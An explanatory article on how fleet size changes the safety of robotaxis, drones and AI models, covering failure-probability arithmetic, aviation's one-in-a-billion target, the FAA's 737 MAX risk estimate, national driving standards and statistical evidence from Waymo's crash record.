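# Governing the safety of robots and AI systems deployed in large numbers

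## How scale changes the safety of a robot or AI system

Robots and AI systems now work in large numbers of near-identical copies. A robotaxi company runs the same driving software in thousands of cars, and a language model developer serves a very large number of people with a few models. Governing the safety of such systems means deciding how many copies may run, where and under what conditions, and preparing for many of them to fail at once. The subject draws on safety engineering, statistics and regulation. Most of the recorded evidence comes from robotaxis, because they fail on public streets where other people see it happen.

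Engineers usually call a system safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take this definition from safety science and stress that it depends on context: the same machine can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. They add that no universal standard fixes how much risk is acceptable, so people decide this sector by sector. The number of copies in use is part of the context. A city may accept a risk from ten cars that it would refuse from ten thousand running the same software.

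### Units, fleets and two ways of failing

A *unit* is one robot or vehicle, or one running copy of an AI model. A *fleet* is all the units that run the same system under one operator or developer. For a language model, the fleet covers everyone's use of that model. *Exposure* is how much use a fleet gets, measured in miles, hours, rides or queries. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by exposure, so three crashes in two million miles is a rate of 1.5 crashes per million miles. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by exposure. A fleet can become safer per mile and still have more crashes. For example, if the crash rate halves while miles driven grow fivefold, the expected number of crashes is 2.5 times as high.

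In a *fleet-wide failure*, many units fail at about the same time from a *shared cause*. The cause may be a software fault, a bad update, a network outage, a security hole or an outside event such as a power cut.

Individual units fail at different times and places, and for different reasons. One robotaxi misjudges a gap, and another scrapes a pole a week later in a different city. In a fleet-wide failure, many units fail from one cause within minutes or hours, whether in one district or on every street the fleet serves. Scale changes the fallback most. When a single car stops, traffic goes round it, a helper frees it and the passenger takes another car. When many stop together, as robotaxis have done in San Francisco and in Wuhan, helpers, tow trucks and replacement cars all run short at once, because the operator planned for scattered failures. A mechanic can repair one car while the others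 keep driving, but a shared cause stays in every unit until the operator removes it, and the operator may have to withdraw the whole fleet in the meantime.

A failure rate doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 is out of action on one day in 4,000. If the cars fail separately, about one stops each day and hardly anyone notices. If they only ever fail together, the entire fleet stops for a day about once every eleven years on average.

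### How large the fleets are

*Waymo confirms fleet size now exceeds 2,000 robotaxis*, published by Automotive World, reported in September 2025 that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had just passed 2,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) says that by October 2026 the company had roughly 4,000 cars and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 American cities. According to the same article, unnamed people told the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo took about a year to double its fleet and now reportedly wants to multiply it by five in 14 months.

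The Chinese operators are close behind. *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet* (Wang, 2026) lists 1,159 cars at Pony.ai and 1,023 at WeRide in February 2026. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, then covered about 20 Chinese cities, but Wang does not give its fleet size. By 30 September Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis (DoNews, *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*). Its finance chief has promised 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year (Asianet Newsable, *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?*, 2026).

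How safe a fleet looks can depend on how its exposure is measured. For delivery drones, the usual measure is the number of deliveries. Zipline (2026), an American company whose drones fly without pilots, reported more than 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, a million of them in the preceding year. A month later, Zipline (2026) announced a plan with Uber for a million deliveries a day, which would match that earlier total roughly every three days. The company also reports 135 million miles flown and says that average human drivers would have had hundreds of crashes over that distance. The comparison is weak because flying and driving carry different hazards, and car crash statistics include nothing like a drone falling onto a garden.

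Even the number of humanoid robots being shipped is uncertain. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that more than 22,000 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Other counts for the same six months range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). Shipment counts also don't measure hours of use. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake stage shows, research and data collection only over the next five years, so many of today's robots probably meet few members of the public.

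AI models exceed all of these. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Counting units makes little sense here because the developer starts and stops copies of a model as demand changes, so the relevant measure of exposure is the number of queries.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the chance that a single use ends in a given failure. The chance that the use passes without it is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of *n* uses pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

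1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure occurs on average once in a million uses. The chance of seeing it at least once is 0.001% in 10 uses, about 0.1% in 1,000 uses, 63% in a million uses and 95% in three million. The chance in a million uses is below 100% because some runs of a million bring two or three failures, and 37% bring none, which keeps the average at one.

If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users sent only one query a week, a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries would appear about 1,200 times that week. At that scale the behaviour is practically certain to occur, and the remaining questions are how often it occurs, how bad it is and whether anyone catches it.

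The formula holds only if p is the same for every use and the uses do not influence each other. Growth violates both conditions, which causes several of the risks below.

### What appears at 10, 100, 1,000 and a million cars

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for almost 30 years, wrote *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* when Waymo had about 1,000 of them. Koopman claims that every tenfold growth of a fleet turns a new set of rare events into regular problems. The last column of the table, which is not part of Koopman's list, shows how often a fleet of each size would meet an event that occurs once in a million rides, at Waymo's present pace of about 125 paid rides per car per week.

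| Cars in the fleet | What Koopman expects | A one-in-a-million-rides event occurs about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The company can claim success if the cars hit nothing and no one films them going the wrong way | once in 15 years |
| 100 | Clogged streets, unsafe drop-offs, wet concrete, collisions with bicycles, towed vehicles and utility poles | once in 18 months |
| 1,000 | Frequent new and messy situations that people muddle through and the software does not | once in 8 weeks |
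| 1,000,000 | Rare circumstances that no operator can avoid addressing | 125 times a week |

Koopman's thresholds are the judgement of an experienced engineer. The essay gives no incident counts to show that they fall at exact powers of ten, and a fleet in a difficult city would surely reach them sooner. Wang reports that analysts treat the thousandth car as the point where a company stops proving its technology and begins routine service. Koopman's account casts doubt on this industry habit, because it places the start of a new class of problems at about that fleet size.

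In one of Koopman's cases, a Waymo car carrying a passenger could not handle a road closure around a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Rarity excuses an operator only when the event was also hard to imagine, and Koopman's main complaint is that anyone could have foreseen this one. Grass fires are common in California, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020.

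### How scale adds risk

Scale changes safety most plainly by increasing exposure. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and each car gives as many rides as it does now, the fleet will give 2.5 million rides a week, and an event that now happens every two weeks will happen two or three times a week even if the software does not change. More exposure also reveals kinds of failure that a smaller fleet has never encountered. A clean record over few miles may mean either that a system has no rare fault or that the fault has not had time to appear.

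A growing fleet usually enters new places as well. The *operating domain* is the set of places, roads, weather and tasks for which the maker designed the system, and a failure rate measured in one domain may not hold in another. In September 2025 nearly all of Waymo's cars were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin, where it seldom snows. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* that in 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission let the company expand across 18 counties, which will more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. The article also reported that the company had brought in a car better equipped for snowy roads. Waymo's spokesperson said that the expansion would be "gradual and guided by its safety framework". In practice the company opens each area when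 it is satisfied with its own tests. A language model has hardly any such boundary, because its users can ask about anything, and each new group of users brings tasks that the developer may never have tried.

Failures with a shared cause do more harm as a fleet grows. Units that run the same program, read the same map and depend on the same network and control centre can all fail if any one of these fails, so their failures are correlated. A software fault that strands ten cars in a fleet of ten can block main roads in every city the company serves when the fleet has 20,000 cars, even though the fault is no more likely. Businesses that build products on the same AI model also share its faults, and may not know that their competitors use it too.

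Units also get in each other's way and compete for the same helpers. Stumpf points out that a larger Waymo fleet needs more remote staff to deal with cars that cause a jam, and more people at the depots to clean and charge them. Some helpers, such as the police, don't work for the operator. An officer can move one stuck car, but Koopman expects the police to tire quickly of doing this for a million cars. He asks who will pay them for it, and who will pay the drivers who sat for half an hour behind a group of stopped robotaxis. Large fleets can also cause problems when nothing fails. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, discusses a law paper on the pollution, road wear, congestion and loss of privacy that very large robotaxi fleets impose on everyone else. Each car adds a little to these problems, and no test of a single car would find them.

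People change their behaviour around a system that they meet every day. A pedestrian who sees fifty robotaxis a day, rather than one a month, may learn that they always yield and step out in front of them. AI models can also adapt to the people who use them. Fearnley and Habli warn that systems which tailor their output to each person can reinforce that person's biases or emotional weak points, and can do so across whole platforms faster than older technology could. Attackers adapt too. Finding a security hole takes about the same effort whether the fleet has ten units or ten thousand, but the reward grows with the size of the fleet. A low failure rate in ordinary use also offers little protection against an attacker. A dangerous answer that comes up once in a million ordinary queries may come up nearly every time once someone has found the wording that produces it, and anyone can copy that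 wording.

### How scale reduces risk

Large fleets improve faster because they collect more data. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* reports that Waymo has found that performance on the central tasks of self-driving, predicting how other road users will move and planning the car's own path, improves in a regular way as engineers add data and computing power. Because larger fleets drive more miles, they fail more often but also reveal their weaknesses sooner. At the pace used in the table, a company with ten cars would encounter its one-in-a-million case after about 15 years, and a company with 20,000 would encounter it within days. It is less certain that average improvement carries over to rare cases. Koopman argues that the situations that surface at 1,000 cars need far more training than a few million miles of driving can supply.

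An operator can correct a fault once and send the repair to the whole fleet over the network (an over-the-air update), whereas what one human driver learns from a crash stays with that driver. This is probably the strongest safety argument for large fleets, but it depends on how quickly engineers repair faults. If they need four weeks to correct a fault that occurs once in a million rides, a fleet of 4,000 cars would meet it about twice more in that time, and a fleet of a million cars would meet it 500 times. To keep the harm before the repair level, repair time would have to shrink in proportion as the fleet grows. The repair must also work, because a faulty update can reach every car in a night too. Koopman objects that the public mostly has only the company's word that repairs work.

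A reader who replied to Koopman's essay objected that it counts every quirk of robotaxis against them but ignores the harm done by the human drivers they replace. Human drivers also do many strange, disruptive and damaging things that never show up as deaths, the reader wrote, citing assaults by ride-hailing drivers as one harm for which statistics exist. The reader is right that a fair comparison should include both. A city that counts the fire engines blocked by robotaxis should also count those blocked by double-parked cars, but few cities have that figure. Robotaxis do far better than human drivers on serious injuries, at least in the operator's own analysis. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that its cars had an estimated 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury over more than 220 million driverless miles. Koopman considers some assumptions in Waymo's statistics too aggressive, but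 the essay's main objection is that injury figures leave out blocked streets and diverted police officers.

This dispute is partly about what the word safety covers. Fearnley and Habli take a definition from engineering that counts harm to health, property and the environment, so a blocked street counts mainly when an ambulance is stuck in it. They also describe how debates about AI have widened the word to include milder harms. The nuisances Koopman lists are borderline cases, and a regulator has to decide whether they count against a fleet before comparing it with human drivers. Even a complete comparison would cover only scattered failures. Human drivers share weather, road closures and bad habits, but they do not share a program, so their record has no comparable figure for a single fault that stops a company's whole fleet at once.

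## Setting a safety target for a whole fleet

A regulator can set a fleet's safety target as a limit on the rate of harm or on total harm. A rate limit caps deaths or injuries per mile, hour or use, and stays the same at every fleet size. A limit on total harm caps the deaths or injuries the fleet may cause in a year or over its life, so the permitted rate falls as the fleet is used more.

### Deaths per mile or deaths per year

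About 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2024. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has a rate of 0.3, a quarter of that. The table compares the two at three levels of annual mileage. The last column shows the rate that would limit the fleet to three deaths a year.

| Miles per year | Deaths at the human rate of 1.2 | Deaths at 0.3 | Rate needed for 3 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
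| 1 billion | 12 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 billion | 120 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 100 billion | 1,200 | 300 | 0.003 |

A regulator that limits the death rate to 0.3 per 100 million miles could approve this fleet at any size. If the limit were instead three deaths a year, the regulator would have to stop the fleet's growth at a billion miles a year, or require it to become a hundred times safer by the time it reached 100 billion, about 3% of all American driving.

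The limit on the total would lead to more deaths here, although it looks more cautious. If the regulator stopped the fleet at a billion miles, people would drive the other 99 billion themselves and kill 1,188 at the human rate, bringing total deaths to 1,191 instead of 300. This calculation assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that robotaxis may also draw passengers from public transport, which is far safer than driving, and weaken its funding. At the rates in the table, the fleet saves lives only if more than a quarter of its miles replace human driving, since 25 billion miles of human driving would kill as many people as the whole fleet does.

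A limit on total deaths suits a known fault better than a comparison with human drivers. Suppose engineers find a software fault that kills one person per 10 billion miles. It contributes only 0.01 of the fleet's 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fleet remains much safer than human drivers. But at 100 billion miles a year, the fault kills ten people annually, and repairing the fleet would prevent those deaths. Aviation regulators use a rate when they approve a design and an expected total when a fault turns up in airplanes that are already flying.

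### Where aviation's one-in-a-billion figure comes from

Designers of large airplanes work to a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour, written 10⁻⁹. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, gives the history of this number in its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British regulators derived it for the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s:

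1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated that failures of the airplane's own systems caused about 10% of those accidents, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. They assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 system failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

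Regulators took the third step for convenience. They could not know whether a design met the 10⁻⁷ limit until someone had analysed all its systems together, and they wanted a number that engineers could apply to one system at a time. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European version of the guidance, says the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". If an airplane has 300 such possible failures, each can meet its limit while the airplane crashes three times as often as the regulators intended.

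Car safety standards don't require even this rough sum. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, makers reduce the risk of each hazard separately. Koopman and Widen point out that nothing in the standard explicitly requires makers to add the risks up. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up.

The FAA also defines the aviation figure in words that refer to a whole fleet. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning not expected during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. A less severe failure, one that seriously reduces safety margins or kills or badly injures a few people, may happen a few times during that total life. The corresponding limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour.

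Whether aviation's numerical limit satisfies its verbal definition depends on the size of the fleet. If 500 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 37.5 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur 0.04 times on average in that time, so it would be unlikely ever to happen. A fleet of 4,800 airliners flying for 45 years would accumulate 648 million hours, and the same failure would have almost an even chance of happening at least once. A million robotaxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, would accumulate 3.65 billion hours a year and have three or four such failures a year on average. To make the failure as unlikely over ten years of robotaxi service as it is over the 500 airliners' 25 years, the limit would have to be about one in a trillion per hour. A car regulator who copied aviation's number without its definition would therefore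 set a much weaker standard.

The number was also never meant to be the only requirement. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the maker calculates it to be, unless the FAA agrees that it could practically never happen. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. The FAA adds that its figures apply to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, and that the figures are not targets for the accident rate.

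### The fleet-risk estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

When a fault appears in airplanes already in service, the FAA estimates how many deaths it would cause if nobody corrected it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the basic calculation as the expected number of occurrences multiplied by their severity. The FAA multiplies the fault's frequency per flight hour by the hours each airplane flies, the number of airplanes and the time they have left. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the fault leads to an accident and the number of people who would die in it.

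The FAA made such an estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX after one crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had acted on a faulty sensor. According to FlightGlobal, the agency issued a directive on 7 November and completed its risk analysis on 3 December. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the result as 15.4 accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, about 45 years. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that this meant 2,921 deaths. It gives the agency's guideline as 0.02, so the estimate of 15.4 accidents was several hundred times the guideline.

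The FAA let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Steve Dickson, who headed the agency when the analysis became public a year later, told a House hearing that officials had believed the directive was enough in the meantime, *Aerospace America* reported. In February 2019 the FAA's safety chief told leaders of the House Transportation Committee that the crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance, according to the committee's *Final Committee Report*. On 10 March a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing total deaths to 346, and the FAA grounded the fleet.

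The flights may have continued despite such a high estimate partly because most of the predicted crashes lay decades ahead. If 4,800 jets each fly for 45 years, 15.4 crashes amount to one per 14,000 airplane-years. Fewer than 400 of the jets were in service that winter, and they flew about 100 airplane-years in the 97 days between the analysis and the second crash. By the FAA's figures, the chance of a crash in that time was below 1%. The second crash may have been very bad luck, but the estimate was more likely much too low.

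One weak point in the FAA's analysis was its assumption about pilots; Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) notes that the analysis depended on how they would respond. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", and Boeing did not tell the FAA.

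An inspector general's review later found that the FAA had broadly followed its own process, though with some weak areas, HSToday reports. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) describes the FAA's revised *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which the agency opened to comment in March 2025. For airplanes carrying at least 150 people, the draft has a guideline of three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life. For smaller airplanes, the guideline is 0.02 fatal accidents, weighted by the share of people aboard who would die. The two agree at 150 people, since 0.02 × 150 = 3. The same limits apply while operators make the repair, except that the limit drops to one expected death when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

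Even that stricter allowance would not have grounded the 737 MAX much earlier, because the 2018 figures underestimated the failure rate. At 190 deaths per crash, those figures gave a little over one expected death for the 97 days of flying.

A regulator of robotaxis could still borrow the method. Suppose a braking fault kills one person per billion miles. In a fleet that drives 200 million miles a year, the expected toll over five years would be one death, below the draft's guideline of three. If the fleet grew to two billion miles a year, the expected toll would rise to ten deaths in five years, and the fault would become a case for compulsory repair. The case for repair thus becomes stronger as the fleet grows, even though the risk per mile is the same. The FAA uses its own values to guide its judgement and does not treat them as binding.

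### Individual and societal risk

*Individual risk* is the chance that a particular person comes to harm, such as a passenger's chance of dying per hour of flight. *Societal risk* describes how often an accident kills a given number of people at once. Suppose two transport services carry the same number of people and each kills 100 of them over ten years, one in 100 separate accidents and the other in a single accident. Each passenger has the same individual risk on either service, but the societal risk of the second is much more concentrated.

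The draft FAA handbook limits individual risk as well as deaths across the fleet. A fault counts as a safety issue if it exposes a passenger to a chance of death above 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Above 10⁻⁶, officials should consider urgent action, and above 10⁻⁵, the airplane should not carry paying passengers. These limits protect people in a small fleet, where few deaths are likely because few people fly. A prototype robotaxi service with ten cars could expose each passenger to a very high risk of death and still never reach a fleet-wide limit of three deaths.

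Some regulators tolerate a large accident less than the same number of deaths in small ones. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Dutch guidance for hazardous sites long went further, allowing an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more deaths only once in ten million years. An accident ten times as deadly thus had to be 100 times as rare, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would have required it to be ten times as rare. In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than the limit for hazardous ones, which also reflects severity. However, the FAA counts any failure with two or more deaths as catastrophic, so the same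 limit applies to two deaths as to 200.

Supporters of these rules point out that a hundred casualties at once can overwhelm hospitals and devastate a town, while scattered accidents do neither. An operator can also learn from the first few small accidents and prevent the rest. And because large accidents are rare, estimates of their probability are less reliable, which supporters say justifies a wider safety margin. Opponents object that each death is equally bad for the person who dies, however many others die that day. If a regulator spends more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one, the same budget saves fewer lives overall.

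Robot fleets complicate the definition of an accident. A bad update could cause 100 crashes in one night, each on a different street and each killing one person. Police would record 100 ordinary accidents, but all would have the same cause and hit the emergency services at once. A limit on societal risk would miss this event unless it applied to deaths per cause as well as deaths per crash. Koopman and Widen's proposed definition of risk allows for such events because it covers patterns of losses, including correlated losses.

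### As good as a competent human driver

For road vehicles, lawmakers have mostly set the safety target by comparison with a human driver instead of as a number. China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving, announced in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). It covers vehicles that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and vehicles that don't need a person to take over within their operating domain (Level 4).

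China's first mandatory national standard for L3/L4 self-driving systems requires them to be at least as safe as a human driver of a certain standard. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5): China Mandates Strict Safety Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2026) translates this as a "qualified human driver", while the Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses "competent and attentive human driver", as does the April draft quoted in Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). A system must also pose no unreasonable risk to its users or to other people on the road. A June draft required makers to support their safety claims with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Citing test mileage or the number of cities covered would not be enough, according to Global China EV's *Lidar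 mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and road safety should be better with these vehicles than without them.

Both countries have thus chosen a good driver as the benchmark, which is stricter than the average of all drivers. The American figure of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles includes crashes caused by drunk, tired and distracted people. Drunk drivers are involved in about three in ten American road deaths, and without those deaths the figure is roughly 0.84. A robotaxi with a rate of 1.0 would therefore be safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober one. Neither test sets a number, so regulators and makers will have to agree on which drivers,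 roads and injuries to count. Robotaxis tend to work in cities at low speeds, so a fair comparison would use human driving on the same streets.

The British law differs from the Chinese standard in its second aim, which applies to the roads as a whole. A fleet that drove more carefully than any human but drew most of its passengers from trains might meet the first aim and fail the second. The Chinese requirement of no unreasonable risk could overlap with this second aim, but it doesn't require a comparison with roads that have no automated vehicles. However, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide to China's rules, reports that a September 2026 industry plan sets a goal for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers.

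The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, instead acts against defects that pose an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered whether a vehicle is safer overall than a human driver. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous behaviour by pointing to a good average, but this approach gives a growing fleet no numerical target to meet.

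### A public failure probability for AI

General AI laws are even vaguer. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act and the main American and Chinese frameworks classify systems by risk without setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They propose that, before any testing begins, a public authority set an acceptable failure probability, δ (delta), and the range of inputs for which the system must meet it. An independent body could then test the system by sampling, without access to its inner workings, and certify it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

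Their main reason is that δ is a value judgement. Engineers can measure how often a system fails, but they can't work out from that how many failures people should accept. Levy and Perl compare δ with a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some deaths in exchange for getting around faster. If the authority publishes δ in advance, the public can contest it, and a company can't choose a comfortable target after seeing its own results.

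Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians, but they did not certify a real product. In their example, the regulator sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divides it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often the car encounters it. Testers then alter images of pedestrians slightly and estimate how often the system stops recognising them. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the certified range, and its guarantee can fail for language models, whose scores often don't follow the statistical distribution it assumes.

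The example also shows how easily a published number can mislead, because the target is a probability per hour while the test gives a probability per altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If each bad image counted as a failure, a failure chance of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow up to 3.6 failures per 100,000 hours, which is 36,000 times the intended limit. An authority would have to state the unit of exposure along with δ, and someone would still have to show that the system meets the target, which is very hard for probabilities this small.

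A language model with a billion users can meet a δ of one in a million per query and still fail every day. The authority could lower δ as use grows or cap the expected number of serious failures, much as the FAA does for faults in airplanes. Levy and Perl don't tie δ to the number of users, but they do ask for new certification after a major update or a change in the system's operating domain. The authority could also require it after a large increase in use.

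Aviation is a weaker precedent for the proposal than claimed. The proposal describes aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure as the product of decades of expert deliberation, but the figure came from round numbers and an arbitrary count of failures, and it has worked alongside design rules that forbid single points of failure. A public δ might still be useful as one requirement among several.

### Who bears the risk behind an average

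A fleet could meet any of the targets so far while shifting risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated vehicles halve road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose that 1,200 people die each year, 200 of them pedestrians. With automated vehicles, 600 die, 400 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else fall from 1,000 to 200. The fleet easily passes a test based on total deaths or deaths per mile, even though most of the benefit goes to people who ride in vehicles and the added risk falls on pedestrians, who may never have used one.

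A citywide average can also hide such a shift between neighborhoods. The San Francisco Fire Department made 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work, and 11 came from in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. This does not show that robotaxis behave worse there, since the district has many emergency calls. But its residents bear more of the consequences when stopped cars delay ambulances.

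Koopman and Widen therefore want regulators to treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together. One would be low net risk. Others could limit the risk to pedestrians or emergency workers, or forbid conduct such as rolling through stop signs, even if a study showed that rolling through prevented some rear-end collisions. They accept that such constraints can reduce a system's theoretical benefit, which is the main argument against the constraints. In the example above, a strict rule that pedestrian deaths may not rise would block a fleet that saves 600 lives a year, unless its maker found a way to protect pedestrians as well. Each added group also makes the evidence thinner, because if a fleet has caused only three deaths, they are too few to establish much about the risk to each of three kinds of victim.

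Regulators could keep the number of groups small and still avoid relying on one average. For example, when some airplanes face a higher risk than others, the draft FAA handbook requires analysts to use the highest individual risk found in any part of the fleet. Regulators could similarly judge a robotaxi fleet by the city, or the group of road users, for which it is most dangerous.

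## Estimating rare failures from miles driven

A regulator who has set a target needs evidence that the fleet meets it. The usual evidence for robots on public streets is a count of failures over a known mileage. This count establishes the rate of scraped bumpers within weeks. But deaths and serious injuries are so rare that a small fleet's record can't establish how often it will cause them, even if it has never caused one.

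### The rule of three

If *p* is now the chance that a single mile ends in a death, *n* miles pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n, as before. For very small p this is almost exactly e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and killed nobody. A high value of p would make that clean record unlikely, so the record counts as evidence against it. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. At the borderline:

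e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after n miles without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. A fleet that has driven a million miles without a death could still have a rate of three deaths per million miles, about 250 times the American average. Its true rate may be far lower, but a million miles is too few to show that.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, written for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than people. A hundred cars driving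 day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of harm, based on 2013 rates for human drivers.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
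| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is in truth 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 11 billion miles are necessary because counts of deaths vary by chance. Over that distance human drivers would kill about 124 people, and a fleet that was 20% safer would kill about 99. A count that averages 99 is often ten higher or lower, so a gap of 25 is just wide enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock also found a lower figure of about five billion miles, but at that distance a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only half the time. For a 5% improvement, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles.

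A large improvement is much easier to prove. Suppose a fleet's death rate is 0.3 per 100 million miles, a quarter of the human rate of 1.2. Over 650 million miles, the fleet would kill about two people and human drivers about eight. If the regulator accepts any fleet that kills no more than three people over that distance, this one would pass almost nine times in ten, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would pass less than one time in 20.

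Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation, tests of particular scenarios, pilot services and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, but they expected uncertainty to remain even then. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time, since the American rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the 19 years to 2013. Ten years after their study, Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly 275 million miles without a driver, but most of those miles came from running a public service.

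### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's June 2026 claim of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes covered driving up to the end of March. Waymo now reports a 95% reduction over 271.3 million miles driven through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, explains the company's method and covers its first 56.7 million miles. Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It classes a crash as serious if the police recorded that anyone, inside or outside the car, died or suffered an incapacitating injury. To calculate the human crash rate, it takes police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways and divides by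 the miles that people drove there. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because drivers fail to report about 32% of them to the police.

The counts in the next table are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use the same standard formula for rare events that Waymo uses and treat the human rate as exact.

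| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
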